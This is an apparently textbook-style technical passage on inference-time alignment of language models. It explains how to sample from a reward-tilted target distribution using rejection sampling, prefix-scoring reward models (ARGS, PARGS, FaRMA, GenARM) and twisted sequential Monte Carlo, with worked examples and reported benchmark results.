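The shortcut works again when the base model's next-token probabilities depend on only a few recent tokens. Suppose they depend only on the current token. V then depends on the prefix only through its last token, the number of positions left and the reward so far, which enters as a common factor. The recursion from the previous section fills in a table backwards, one position at a time. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 20 positions, this takes about 5 × 10^10 multiplications, which a single graphics processor can do in seconds.

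The same method handles constraints that a finite automaton can check. A finite automaton reads a response one token at a time and moves among a fixed set of states. The ban on c uses two states, "no c so far" and "c has appeared", and parity uses "even" and "odd". More useful automata check that a response contains a required phrase or follows a date format. The table then needs an entry for every combination of automaton state and base-model state.

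Even the knapsack constraint fits this pattern, with the running total as the state. The table is short when the weights are small, because few totals are possible, but it can be too large to compute when each weight has hundreds of digits. The constraint is easy to check in both cases, so how easy a response is to check does not determine how hard V is to compute.

A transformer has no small state of this kind, but one can replace it with a model that does, just for looking ahead. The usual choice is a hidden Markov model. It moves at random between a limited number of hidden states and emits a token from each one, and developers can fit it to text sampled from the base model. The procedure has three steps:

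1. Fill in a table of V for every combination of hidden state, automaton state and number of positions left.
2. During generation, keep a probability for each hidden state given the prefix, and average the table entries with those probabilities to get an estimate of V for each candidate token.
3. Multiply the estimates by the transformer's own next-token probabilities and sample.

With 1,000 hidden states, a 10-state automaton and 50,000 tokens, filling the table for 20 positions takes about 10^10 multiplications. If the hidden Markov model gives every token some probability, the estimate of V is zero only for prefixes that can't be completed to satisfy the constraint, so every finished response satisfies it. The relative probabilities of these responses will be wrong wherever the hidden Markov model predicts the transformer's continuations badly. Lin and colleagues cite two earlier studies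 in which sequence models with tractable exact sums performed worse than models without them, so bad predictions are a real concern. The method also helps little when the reward comes from a neural network reading the whole text, because no small automaton is known to reproduce its scores.

### Rejection sampling and coverage

Rejection sampling from the base model avoids computing V at all. Keeping each complete response y with probability φ(y)/M, where M is the largest tilt any response has, gives exact samples from π*. A draw survives with average probability Z/M, so the expected number of draws is

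M / Z = max over y of π*(y) / π_ref(y)

Rohatgi and colleagues call this ratio the sequence-level coverage coefficient. It is the largest factor by which any response is more probable under the target than under the base model. In the two-token example from the previous section, it is 9/1.8 = 5.

If all rewards lie between 0 and R, every tilt is at most exp(R/β) and Z is at least 1. Rejection sampling therefore needs at most about exp(R/β) draws on average. This bound does not depend on the length of the response or the number of possible continuations, even when a vocabulary of 50,000 gives 10^94 of them. For R = 5, the bound is about 22,000 draws at β = 0.5 and about 5 × 10^21 at β = 0.1.

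These are worst cases. Suppose a share p of the base model's responses have reward R and the rest have reward 0. The expected number of draws is then close to the smaller of exp(R/β) and 1/p. With p at 1% and β = 0.1, rejection sampling takes about 100 draws, far fewer than the bound of 5 × 10^21. If p is 10^−30, the number of draws does reach that bound, but π* then puts a total probability of only about 5 × 10^−9 on the rewarded responses, so sampling from the base model would give nearly the same results as sampling from π*.

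When M is unknown, Rohatgi and colleagues analyse a version that estimates Z from a first batch of samples and needs only an upper limit on the coverage coefficient. Their bound on the number of draws includes a sizeable constant factor. For a coefficient of 22,000 and an error of at most 1% in the probability of any event, the bound is about 4.2 million draws.

In the worst case, no method that only samples from the base model and scores finished responses can do much better than rejection sampling. To prove this, Rohatgi and colleagues use a base model that generates uniform random bits. They choose a number C, set β = 1/log C, and give a reward of 1 to a random set containing a fraction 10/C of all strings, and 0 to the rest. Each rewarded string has tilt C, so the target puts at least 90% of its probability on the set. An algorithm that scores fewer than C/40 strings will probably never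 see a rewarded one. It then can't distinguish this task from one in which every reward is zero and the right answer is to sample from the base model. Since exp(R/β) equals C here, the lower bound matches the number of samples rejection sampling needs, up to a constant factor. Unlike the SAT argument, this one would hold even for a computer of unlimited speed, because the algorithm doesn't have enough information about which strings are rewarded.

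Information about unfinished responses changes the picture. The action-level coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between the target's and the base model's probability for a single next token:

max over prefixes and tokens of π*(y_t | y_{1:t−1}) / π_ref(y_t | y_{1:t−1})

By the next-token rule, this coefficient is the largest ratio V(y_{1:t}) / V(y_{1:t−1}). With the exact V, one can apply rejection sampling to each token separately, and Rohatgi and colleagues show that the total computation then grows with the coefficient times the length, apart from logarithmic factors. In the two-token example, the rule multiplies B's probability by 2.78 as the first token and by 1.8 as the second, and the product is the sequence-level figure of 5.

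Multiplying over many tokens makes the sequence-level coefficient grow exponentially. Botta and colleagues give the simplest case, in which bits are uniform and only the all-zeros string is acceptable. The target doubles the probability of 0 at every position, so the action-level coefficient is 2 and the sequence-level coefficient is 2^D for strings of length D. Sampling whole strings takes D · 2^D generated bits on average, while sampling bit by bit with a perfect check on each prefix takes 2D. At D = 20, these averages are about 21 million bits and 40 bits.

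Botta and colleagues' check tests only whether a prefix can still lead to an acceptable string. That is enough to produce an acceptable string but not to sample from π*. If strings have two bits and the rule is "at least one zero", the target gives 00, 01 and 10 a probability of 1/3 each. The prefix 1 passes the check, so the bit-by-bit sampler writes it half the time and then has to write 0. It therefore produces 10 with probability 1/2, and 00 and 01 with probability 1/4 each. The exact V corrects this because it is the share of continuations that succeed, which is 1 after a 0 and 1/2 after a 1.

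Rejection sampling needs more draws for longer responses when R/β grows with length or when success becomes rarer. With the reward that counts ones, R/β grows, and the sequence-level coefficient is about 1.46^T, or 3 × 10^82 for 500 bits, even though the target never multiplies the probability of a single bit by more than 1.46. With the ban on the token c, success becomes rarer. Only a share (2/3)^T of responses avoid c, so getting one takes about 3,300 draws for 20 tokens and 4 × 10^17 for 100.

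Measured success rates vary a lot. Rohatgi and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, for a sentence without the letter "e", and required 32 tokens with no early stop. It succeeded in 6 of 10,000 attempts, so rejection sampling would need about 1,700 attempts per success. In another experiment, a small model had to complete sequences of brackets so that every bracket closed properly. For 12 difficult starting sequences, a correct completion took an average of about 16 to 58 complete attempts, depending on the sequence. That many attempts is practical for 17-token completions, and rejection sampling gives exact samples.

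### The price of naive rollouts

Without a formula for V, the obvious approach is to sample several base-model completions, called rollouts, for each candidate next token and average their tilts. The estimate is unbiased and the method works with any reward, but it requires generating many tokens.

For a response of 500 tokens, with 50 candidates at each position and 16 rollouts for each candidate, every position requires 800 rollouts. Each rollout runs to the end of the response, which is about 250 tokens away on average. Even though the method ignores every token outside the 50 candidates, it generates 500 · 800 · 250, or about 100 million, tokens to produce one response. The reward model also has to score 400,000 completed texts.

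The 100 million tokens used by the rollouts are enough to sample 200,000 complete responses. With R = 5 and β = 0.5, rejection sampling with a known maximum reward needs at most about 22,000 responses on average, or 11 million tokens. It therefore uses at least nine times fewer tokens than the rollouts, and its samples are exact. Rollouts make sense only when the sequence-level coefficient is too large for rejection sampling and a few continuations are still enough to tell good candidates from bad ones.

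Sixteen rollouts are often too few for that. Suppose one continuation in 100 earns a reward of 5, again at β = 0.5, and the rest earn 0. The true V is about 221. With probability 0.85, all 16 rollouts miss the reward and the estimate is 1. Otherwise the estimate is at least 1,378. The estimate is therefore never close to the true value, and two candidates with the same distribution of rewards can easily get weights that differ by a factor of over a thousand.

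With a hard constraint, the estimates can all be zero. If rollouts for the sentence without an "e" succeeded at the measured rate of 6 in 10,000, there would be about a 62% chance that all 800 rollouts for the first token failed, leaving no basis for choosing between candidates. Importance sampling can make successes more common by drawing rollouts from a better-suited proposal distribution, then using weights to correct for the change. A learned approximation of V removes the need for rollouts during generation, but its errors can build up over a long response.

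## Using a reward model to score partial responses

The cheapest way around the sum over continuations is to use the reward model's own score for the prefix in place of β log V, although developers trained that model on finished responses. The next-token rule becomes

π(y_t | y_{1:t−1}) ∝ π_ref(y_t | y_{1:t−1}) · exp( r(y_{1:t}) / β )

This rule adds r(y_{1:t})/β to the base model's log-probability for each candidate token, then normalises with a single sum over the vocabulary. *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) reduces the computation further by scoring only the k tokens with the highest base probability. With k = 10, a 500-token response takes 5,000 reward-model calls, compared with 400,000 for the rollouts in the previous section. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) still gives this rule as the general form of token-level reward guidance.

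Khanov and colleagues tested the rule on HH-RLHF, a public set of conversations labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness. Their base model was LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned on the preferred responses. With k = 10 and β ≈ 0.67, always taking the top-scoring candidate raised the average reward by 19.56% over taking the base model's most likely token. GPT-4 rated the responses as better or equal in 64.33% of comparisons. The percentage gain in reward is hard to interpret, because Bradley-Terry training leaves the zero point of the reward arbitrary and because they used the same reward model to choose tokens and to score the finished responses.

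Always choosing the top candidate also means not sampling from π*. In the two-token example, it would always produce BB, even with the exact V. Khanov and colleagues also describe a version that samples from the adjusted probabilities, which is the one to compare with π*.

### Why training leaves prefix scores undetermined

Rashid and colleagues prove that a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on complete responses can give a prefix any score. They write the score of a prefix as the sum of the rewards for its tokens. The loss has no term for unfinished responses, so training constrains only the total for a complete response, and many ways of dividing that total among the tokens fit the data equally well.

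One way to divide the reward among tokens is to put all of it on the last token and score every unfinished prefix zero. The sampler then follows the base model until the final token. In the two-token example, the probability that the first token is B stays at 0.20. After B, the sampler uses the scores of finished responses and chooses B again with probability 0.9. BB therefore has probability 0.18 instead of 0.50, and the sampler achieves only about 28% of the possible improvement in J over the base model.

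Other prefix scores fit the training data equally well but distort the probabilities more. If the prefix A scores 5 and the prefix B scores 0, the probability of BB falls to about 0.0015, far below the base model's 0.10.

But zero scores are sometimes correct. If a string of fair coin flips only has to contain an even number of ones, V is 1/2 for every unfinished prefix, so following the base model until the last bit samples from π* exactly. The loss on finished responses can't distinguish this case from the two-token example, because the two differ in the base model's continuations.

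### How reward models score unfinished text in practice

The theorem describes only what the loss determines. A real reward model is a neural network that extrapolates from finished text to unfinished text, and its scores for unfinished text may or may not be useful.

Rashid and colleagues checked this with 40 pairs of summaries. They left ten pairs whole and cut ten each to 25%, 50% and 75% of their length. Two people picked the more promising summary in each pair. The reward model agreed with them 80% of the time on whole summaries, but only 43% of the time on summaries cut to half their length and 50% of the time on those cut to 25% or 75%, which is no better than guessing. Each percentage is very uncertain because it comes from only ten pairs.

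Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From Outcomes to Processes*, ran a larger test on HH-RLHF. They measured how often a reward model gives the higher score to the prefix of the response that people preferred. It did so 57% of the time with 5-token prefixes and 60% with 50-token prefixes. They want this to be 100%, so that a better response never has a lower-scoring prefix than a worse one, a property they call score consistency.

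That ideal is too strict for sampling from π*. Five tokens rarely determine which response will be better, so even the exact β log V would fall short of 100%. In the two-token example, AA and BA have the same reward, so score consistency would give A and B the same score, and the first token would still be B with probability 0.20. The 57% figure therefore shows that early scores contain little information about the outcome, but not how much the best possible score could contain.

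Some researchers are more optimistic. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (2024) argues that ordinary reward models stay accurate on prefixes that end at a natural break in meaning, where their scores approximate the expected reward of the base model's continuations. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) reports that, on 50 prompts, the correlation between partial and final scores rises steadily as the partial response gets longer. But token-by-token guidance has to rank candidates that differ in only one token, often in the middle of a sentence. Neither finding shows that reward models can do this. Expected reward is also the wrong quantity for π*, as the two-token example showed.

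Inaccurate prefix scores can make a model worse at its task. Xie and colleagues found that the ARGS rule reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 54.0% to 45.5% for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and from 61.5% to 55.0% for a 3-billion-parameter one.

### Training on prefixes of every length

The repair that Rashid and colleagues propose, PARGS, is to train the reward model on prefixes as well. For a preferred response y^w and a rejected response y^l, they apply the Bradley-Terry loss at each length t:

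−log σ( r(y^w_{1:t}) − r(y^l_{1:t}) )

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Each prefix gets the label of the full response it came from, so the method needs no new human judgements, which would be hard to get because people find unfinished texts difficult to compare. To limit the compute needed for training, Rashid and colleagues use a random selection of prefixes, with 1.5 to 2 times as many examples as the original dataset. Generation uses the same rule as ARGS, with sampling.

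Their Lemma 2 describes what the prefix scores converge to with unlimited data and a flexible enough model:

σ( r(prefix 1) − r(prefix 2) ) = P(response 1 preferred to response 2 | prefix 1, prefix 2)

The difference between two prefixes' scores is the log-odds that a response starting with the first prefix beats one starting with the second, for responses drawn from the preference data. The scores therefore have a definite meaning, but they are not soft values.

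Suppose the preference data for the two-token example come from the base model and labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model. A response starting with B then beats one starting with A with probability 0.5 · 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.9 = 0.7. B's score exceeds A's by log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85, about half the 1.61 difference in soft value. Each win counts equally, however large the reward, so the rare high rewards that dominate V have less influence on the score.

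| Quantity used as the prefix score | Score of B minus score of A | First token is B | Response is BB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero for every prefix | 0 | 0.200 | 0.180 |
| Log-odds of winning (PARGS) | 0.85 | 0.368 | 0.332 |
| Expected reward | 1.10 | 0.429 | 0.386 |
| Soft value (exact) | 1.61 | 0.556 | 0.500 |
| Best reachable reward | 2.20 | 0.692 | 0.623 |

With three or more prefixes, the conditions in Lemma 2 can be impossible to satisfy together. For example, if we add a prefix C whose continuations all have reward ln 3, C beats A with probability 0.75 and B with probability 0.5. B and C then need equal scores because they tie, but different scores because they beat A with different probabilities. No network, however flexible, can satisfy all three conditions with a single score per prefix, so training produces a compromise between them.

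In *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) criticised their own earlier method, PARGS. They construct a dataset in which the best response beats a mediocre one, and the mediocre one beats two bad responses that share a prefix with the best. That shared prefix wins only one of its three comparisons, so PARGS scores it below the mediocre response's prefix. Their replacement, FaRMA, trains each prefix's score to equal the highest score among its one-token extensions, so the score is the highest reward reachable from that prefix. A single call to the FaRMA reward model also scores every possible next token.

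One objection to PARGS is that it depends on how often each continuation appears in the data. Some dependence on frequency is right for sampling from π*, because V is an average over the base model's continuations, but PARGS averages wins and losses over the responses in the dataset instead. FaRMA ignores frequency and overshoots in the two-token example, as the last row of the table shows.

### A ratio of two policies

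Rashid and colleagues also work out how the PARGS sampler relates to RLHF. For each length t, let π_t be the policy that RLHF would produce if responses stopped after t tokens and the prefix score were the reward:

π_t(y_{1:t}) ∝ π_ref(y_{1:t}) exp( r(y_{1:t}) / β )

Theorem 3 of the PARGS paper states that the sampler's next-token probability is proportional to π_t(y_{1:t}) / π_{t−1}(y_{1:t−1}). The numerator and denominator come from two different RLHF problems, one for each prefix length, whereas in the exact rule's ratio both come from the same distribution over full responses.

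Rashid and colleagues argue that none of these policies is necessarily better than the others, and that a sampler has to mix them to be fast and have meaningful prefix scores. The claim about mixing is reasonable, but the first claim is less convincing if the aim is to optimise the reward of finished responses, because only the full-length policy does that.

The sampler is exact if the prefix score equals β log V(y_{1:t}) plus a constant that depends only on the length t. Then π_t is the distribution of the first t tokens under π*.

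The reward that counts ones meets this condition when the base model picks each bit with a fair coin flip. At β = 1, log V is the number of ones so far plus a term that depends only on length, so scoring a prefix by its ones gives exact samples. Bradley-Terry training on prefixes would not produce this score, because the remaining random bits move the win probabilities closer to one half.

### Writing the reward as a log-probability

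A different way to determine the prefix scores is to restrict the form of the reward. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, write it as a sum of log-probabilities from a second language model π_r:

r(y) = Σ_t log π_r(y_t | y_{1:t−1})

π_r is trained on complete responses with the Bradley-Terry loss. Since π_r is a probability distribution, its values for all complete responses determine its next-token probabilities, so prefix scores are no longer ambiguous. Each token is sampled from π_ref(y_t | y_{1:t−1}) · π_r(y_t | y_{1:t−1})^(1/β), normalised over the vocabulary. This takes one pass through each model per token. *PARM* (2025) and *UniARM* (2026) keep the same form of reward and extend the method to several preferences at once.

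Xu and colleagues prove that any reward can take this form after subtracting a constant for each prompt, so the restriction doesn't rule out any target distribution over finished responses. But this doesn't make the token-by-token sampler exact, because π_r in effect sums exp(r) over continuations with equal weight, while V weights them by their base probabilities.

In the two-token example at β = 1, π_r gives B a probability of 10/12 as the first token, and the sampler chooses B with the correct probability, 0.556. The sampler is correct here only because the base model splits evenly after B. If the base model followed B with another B nine times in ten, the correct probability would be 0.672, but the sampler's would still be 0.556. At other values of β, the even split isn't enough. At β = 0.5, for example, the sampler chooses B with probability 0.862 instead of 0.911.

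### Measured rewards

Rashid and colleagues compared PARGS with other methods on summaries of Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset), using GPT2-large as the base model, and on HH dialogue, using Llama-2-7b. They scored 100 samples per method with a reward model trained on full responses, separate from the one that guided PARGS. The table gives average rewards with standard errors.

| Method | TL;DR summaries | HH dialogue |
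|---|---|---|
| Base model, top-k sampling | −0.11 ± 0.28 | −1.42 ± 0.21 |
| Controlled decoding | 0.32 ± 0.33 | −1.08 ± 0.21 |
| ARGS (greedy) | 1.57 ± 0.21 | −0.97 ± 0.19 |
| PARGS, greedy | 2.06 ± 0.20 | −0.97 ± 0.18 |
| PARGS, sampling | 2.36 ± 0.20 | −0.88 ± 0.19 |
| Best of 10 | 2.20 ± 0.19 | 0.17 ± 0.18 |
| DPO | 0.81 ± 0.26 | −0.79 ± 0.31 |
| PPO | 2.41 ± 0.23 | not reported |

Controlled decoding learns its prefix scores from base-model rollouts. Best-of-10 sampling draws ten complete responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. DPO trains the language model directly on the preference pairs. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF.

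On the summaries, PARGS comes close to PPO without changing the base model, and its advantage over ARGS is much larger than chance would explain. Some of that advantage comes from sampling instead of always taking the top candidate, since it shrinks from 0.79 to 0.49 when both methods use greedy selection. On dialogue, the greedy versions of PARGS and ARGS tie. PARGS beats only one baseline there, top-k sampling, by a statistically significant margin, and best of 10 does far better than PARGS.

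The added computation depends on the reward model's size relative to the base model. With ten candidates per token, the reward model adds 4.3 times the base model's computation for the summaries, but only 0.47 times for dialogue, where the reward model is about a twentieth of the base model's size. Best of 10 always adds nine times the base model's computation.

Later experiments weaken the case for PARGS. When the same group repeated the summary comparison with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, ARGS scored 1.46 ± 0.16 and PARGS 1.56 ± 0.19, while FaRMA scored 2.05 ± 0.15 with about a tenth as many reward-model calls. *Beyond Reference-Based Evaluation* (2026) tested all three on grammar correction. ARGS averaged 2.98 and PARGS 2.96, no better than the unguided model's 3.02, while FaRMA averaged 3.53.

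Xie and colleagues trained a reward model on prefixes with inherited labels, much as PARGS does, and used it for greedy guidance on HH-RLHF. The text became repetitive, and the average reward was lower than with ARGS (2.37 compared with 2.51, using a 3-billion-parameter model). The average rose to 2.60 when they discarded training pairs whose inherited label disagreed with how a full-response reward model ranked the prefixes, and gave more weight to pairs with a clear difference in score. These differences are small compared with the reported spreads of 0.13 to 0.24.

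None of these averages measures how close a sampler is to π*. In the two-token example, always answering BB earns an average reward of 2.20, twice the 1.10 that π* earns. The sampler with zero prefix scores earns only 0.40, but its divergence from π* is 0.27, compared with 0.69 for always answering BB. Average reward therefore ranks the sampler further from π* first. The RLHF objective, J, falls as the divergence from π* grows, so it ranks the two correctly.

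*Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to such a test by plotting reward against divergence from the base model at different guidance strengths. On TL;DR summaries, the reward under ARGS starts to fall once the divergence exceeds 0.4. This can't happen with exact samples from π*, because their average reward never falls as β shrinks and the divergence grows.

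## Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

When a prefix score is wrong, the samplers in the previous section draw from the wrong distribution, and no later step corrects the error. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) corrects it by drawing tokens from a convenient distribution, the proposal, and weighting each response to account for the difference between the proposal and π*. With poor prefix scores, SMC needs more samples but still converges to π*. Zhao and colleagues apply a variant, twisted SMC, to language models, using twist functions in place of the continuation value V.

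### Importance sampling, and why it fails on rare responses

The simplest version uses no prefix scores at all. Importance sampling draws K complete responses from a proposal q and gives each one the weight

w(y) = π_ref(y) φ(y) / q(y)

The average weight estimates Z, because averaging over draws from q cancels the q in the denominator and leaves Σ_y π_ref(y) φ(y). To return a single response, the method picks one of the K with probability proportional to its weight. Unlike rejection sampling, it doesn't need the largest tilt and always finishes after K draws, but it samples from π* only approximately.

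If the proposal were π*, every weight would equal Z. If the proposal is the base model, each response's weight is its tilt. In the two-token example, BB has base probability 0.1 and tilt 9, the other three responses have tilt 1, and Z is 1.8. With K = 4 draws, the chance that none is BB is 66%. All four weights are then 1, the estimate of Z is 1, and the method returns an ordinary base-model response. Otherwise the estimate is at least 3, and the average over all cases is 1.8. The method returns BB with probability 0.27, compared with 0.10 under the base model and 0.50 under π*. With K = 16, this probability rises to 0.43.

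These numbers get much worse when good responses are rare. If nearly all of the target's probability lies on responses that the base model produces once in 100,000 attempts, 1,000 draws will include none of them 99% of the time. This failure can't be detected from the weights, because the draws may all have similar weights and look like a good sample.

Importance sampling also wastes computation. It computes each response's weight only after the last token, so if a 500-token response goes wrong at the fifth token, the sampler still generates the other 495.

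### Weighting and resampling prefixes

SMC weights the responses while they are still growing. For each length t < T it uses a positive function ψ_t, the twist, to define an intermediate target over prefixes, proportional to

π_ref(y_{1:t}) ψ_t(y_{1:t})

At t = T the tilt φ takes the place of the twist, so the last target is π* whatever the twists were. Extending a prefix by one token gives the incremental weight

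w_t = [ π_ref(y_t | y_{1:t−1}) / q(y_t | y_{1:t−1}) ] · [ ψ_t(y_{1:t}) / ψ_{t−1}(y_{1:t−1}) ]

with ψ_0 = 1. The first ratio corrects for the proposal. The second measures how much the new token has improved the prefix's prospects, according to the twists. The algorithm of Zhao and colleagues then goes as follows:

1. Start K partial responses, called particles, from the same prompt.
2. Extend each particle by one token drawn from the proposal.
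3. Compute the incremental weight of each particle.
4. Resample: fill K slots by drawing particles with replacement, with probabilities proportional to their weights. Particles with high weights tend to get several copies, and those with low weights tend to disappear.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 up to the last token. There, compute the weights with φ and skip the resampling.
6. Return the K responses with their final weights, or pick one of them in proportion to those weights.

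The estimate of Z multiplies the average weights of all the steps:

Ẑ = Π_{t=1}^{T} (1/K) Σ_k w_t^k

The product has to run to T to include the reward. Zhao and colleagues' pseudocode stops at T − 1, but the formula in their main text is correct.

Resampling after every token is optional. A common rule is to resample only when the effective sample size, (Σ_k w_k)² / Σ_k w_k², falls below a threshold. The effective sample size is K when all the weights are equal and 1 when a single particle has all the weight. Between resampling steps, each particle's weight is the product of its incremental weights since the last resampling.

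In the two-token example with K = 4, the base model as the proposal, and the exact values ψ(A) = 1 and ψ(B) = 5 as twists, the first draws might be A, A, A and B. Their weights are 1, 1, 1 and 5, with an average of 2 and an effective sample size of about 2.3. Resampling fills each slot with a copy of B with probability 5/8, so the most likely result is one A and three copies of B.

At the second token, the weight is the tilt of the response divided by the twist of its prefix. This weight is 1 for AA and AB, 1/5 = 0.2 for BA, and 9/5 = 1.8 for BB. If the four particles end as AA, BA, BA and BB, the average weight is 0.8. The estimate of Z is then 2 · 0.8 = 1.6, and the method returns BB with probability 1.8/3.2 ≈ 0.56. The base model starts with B only a fifth of the time, but after resampling, three of the four particles have that prefix.

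### An unbiased estimate, a biased sample

The estimate of Z is correct on average for any positive twists, even inaccurate ones. When the method resamples, a slot receives particle i with probability w_i / Σ_k w_k, and the estimate of Z contains the factor (1/K) Σ_k w_k. Their product is w_i / K, so on average each particle contributes in proportion to its weight, as it would without resampling. Along a single response, each ψ_t appears in the numerator of one incremental weight and the denominator of the next. The twists therefore cancel, and the product of the incremental weights is π_ref(y) φ(y) / q(y), the weight from importance sampling.

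Zhao and colleagues prove this by treating a whole run, including its discarded particles and resampling choices, as one draw from a much larger space. Ẑ is then the ordinary importance weight of that draw. The proof requires a nonzero chance of reaching every response with a positive tilt. If the twist were zero on a prefix that could still lead to such a response, that prefix would be permanently removed and the estimate would be too low.

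The returned response doesn't have this property. The method picks each particle with probability equal to its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. That sum is random, and the average of a ratio isn't the ratio of the averages. With K = 1, the method returns its only draw whatever its weight, so the output follows the proposal. The bias shrinks as K grows. It disappears if one repeats the run many times and weights each returned response by its run's Ẑ, because runs that missed the good responses tend to have a low Ẑ.

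Bad twists therefore leave Ẑ unbiased but can make it very noisy. The table shows exact results for four particles in the two-token example. "Swapped" means ψ(A) = 5 and ψ(B) = 1, so resampling favours the wrong prefix.

| Method, K = 4 | Average of Ẑ | Standard deviation of Ẑ | Returned response is BB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling from the base model | 1.8 | 1.20 | 0.27 |
| SMC, base-model proposal, exact twists | 1.8 | 1.03 | 0.33 |
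| SMC, base-model proposal, swapped twists | 1.8 | 2.61 | 0.10 |
| SMC, twist-induced proposal, exact twists | 1.8 | 0 | 0.50 |

SMC with swapped twists does worse than importance sampling, and at this K its output contains BB no more often than the base model's. SMC with exact twists and the base model as proposal does only slightly better than importance sampling. The large improvement in the last row comes from using a different proposal.

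### Letting the twists choose the tokens

Zhao and colleagues call a procedure optimal if its weights have no randomness, so that Ẑ equals Z in every run. They show that this requires the intermediate targets to be the prefix distributions of π* and the proposal to be the next-token rule of π*. The first condition makes the optimal twist V(y_{1:t}), up to a constant for each length. Using the base model as the proposal with exact twists meets the first condition but not the second. The base model still proposes A 80% of the time, so resampling has to correct the proportions afterwards with a limited number of particles.

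The twist-induced proposal uses the twists to choose tokens as well:

q(y_t | y_{1:t−1}) ∝ π_ref(y_t | y_{1:t−1}) ψ_t(y_{1:t})

This is the exact next-token rule with ψ_t in place of V. Among all proposals, it gives the one-step weights the lowest variance. For t < T the weight becomes

w_t = Σ_a π_ref(a | y_{1:t−1}) ψ_t(y_{1:t−1}, a) / ψ_{t−1}(y_{1:t−1})

which doesn't depend on which token the method drew. In the two-token example, the first token is B with probability 1.0/1.8 = 0.556, and every particle gets weight 0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · 5 = 1.8. At the second token, with φ as the last twist, the weight is 1/1 = 1 after A and (0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 9)/5 = 1 after B. Ẑ is 1.8 in every run, and even a single particle is an exact sample from π*.

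The twist-induced proposal needs a twist for every possible next token, while the base-model proposal needs one only for the tokens it drew. A network can output all the twists in one pass, just as a language model outputs all its next-token probabilities. In two of their four experiments, Zhao and colleagues put a small network on top of the frozen base model, which adds little computation. In the other two, they trained a separate transformer for the twists, which roughly doubles the computation of each forward pass. At the last token, evaluating φ exactly for every candidate would take one reward-model call per vocabulary entry. Zhao and colleagues instead use a learned approximation ψ_T there and multiply the final weight by φ/ψ_T, so that errors in ψ_T don't change the final target.

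Twists that give good next-token probabilities may still work poorly for resampling. Next-token probabilities depend only on the relative values of the twists for candidates after the same prefix. Resampling compares particles with different prefixes, so the twists also need the right scale from one prefix to another. For example, multiplying all the twists after one prefix by 100 leaves every next-token probability unchanged, but it makes resampling fill most of the slots with copies of that prefix. Zhao and colleagues trained factors only to give good next-token probabilities, then used them as twists, and found that resampling could make the estimates of log Z worse than not resampling.

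### Bounding log Z from both sides

A user of SMC can't directly see how close the returned response is to a sample from π*. Zhao and colleagues measure this using two bounds on log Z.

The lower bound is the average of log Ẑ over many runs. Ẑ is right on average, but because the logarithm is concave, log Ẑ is too low on average. With K = 1, the bound is log Z − KL(q || π*), which is J(q)/β, the RLHF objective in units of β. Ordinary RLHF training therefore raises the one-particle bound by changing q, while SMC raises the bound by adding particles. In the two-token example, importance sampling from the base model gives a bound of 0.22 with one draw and 0.41 with four, compared with a true log Z of log 1.8 ≈ 0.59.

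A lower bound alone can't show that the sampler has missed something, because if every run misses the rare good responses, the runs all give similar values that are too low. The upper bound addresses this by including one exact sample from π* among the K particles. At each resampling step, the sample's prefix is guaranteed one slot and can also be drawn for others, while the other K − 1 particles proceed as usual. Responses that matter to the target, which have large weights, now appear in the guaranteed slot as often as they should, and the average of log Ẑ is at least log Z. In the example, with one exact response and three from the base model, the upper bound is 0.78.

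The lower bound is below log Z by at least KL(returned || π*), where "returned" is the distribution of the response the method picks. The upper bound is above log Z by at least KL(π* || returned). The sum of the two divergences is therefore at most the difference between the bounds. In the example, the sum is 0.24 and the difference is 0.37. Both bounds approach log Z as K grows, for any proposal that can produce every response. But they hold for averages over runs, so the estimate from a single run can fall on the wrong side of log Z.

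Rejection sampling can supply the exact sample when it is feasible, even if it is slow. For infilling, where the task is to write text that leads into a given continuation, one can instead sample 25 tokens from the base model and treat the last 10 as the given continuation. The first 15 are then an exact sample from the target for that continuation. For a learned reward and a small β, both methods may be unavailable, leaving only the lower bound.

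The same estimate of log Z can be used to measure how far any trained policy q is from the target π*: KL(q || π*) = E_q[log( q(y) / (π_ref(y) φ(y)) )] + log Z. The next section uses this measure to compare ways of training twists.

### A test on rare outputs

Zhao and colleagues tested both proposals on a task where samples from the target are very hard to find. The base model was TinyStories-33M, a small model that writes simple stories, and it continued a standard story opening by 10 tokens. The tilt was 1 if a classifier gave the text a more than 99% chance of being toxic, and 0 otherwise. Sampling from such a target helps developers see what a model's rare bad outputs look like. Rejection sampling could take hundreds of thousands of base-model responses to find one that passed the threshold, but it supplied exact samples for the upper bounds.

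The experiment compared importance sampling and SMC, each with the base model and with the twist-induced proposal. The twists came from a contrastive training method, which the next section covers.

| Proposal | Importance sampling | SMC with resampling |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Generally found no response over the threshold | Bounds met, but only with many particles |
| Twist-induced | Bounds met with orders of magnitude fewer particles | The same |

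In the first row, resampling with learned twists gave nearly exact samples, while the same proposal without resampling failed. In the second row, where the twists chose the tokens, resampling neither helped nor hurt. Resampling only when the effective sample size was low gave similar results to resampling at every token.

The weight formula for the twist-induced proposal explains this. V satisfies a recursion in which the value of a prefix is the average of the values of its extensions, and the weights differ between particles only where the learned twists violate that recursion. If the twists nearly satisfy it, the particles have nearly equal weights and resampling has little to correct. Resampling can even do slight harm, because when four particles have equal weights, drawing four with replacement drops any given one 32% of the time.

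The result came from one small model and 10-token outputs. Errors in the twists can't build up much over so few tokens, so resampling may still be useful for longer text. The experiment also favours SMC over the base model, because Zhao and colleagues chose a threshold that the base model almost never meets to make the contrast clear.

### SMC without learned twists

Some methods avoid training twists by building the intermediate targets from information already in the prefix. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew et al., 2023) takes this approach. Zhao and colleagues describe its targets as using information about each token or a few steps ahead. Such targets suit constraints that can be checked during generation, such as a limit on word length.

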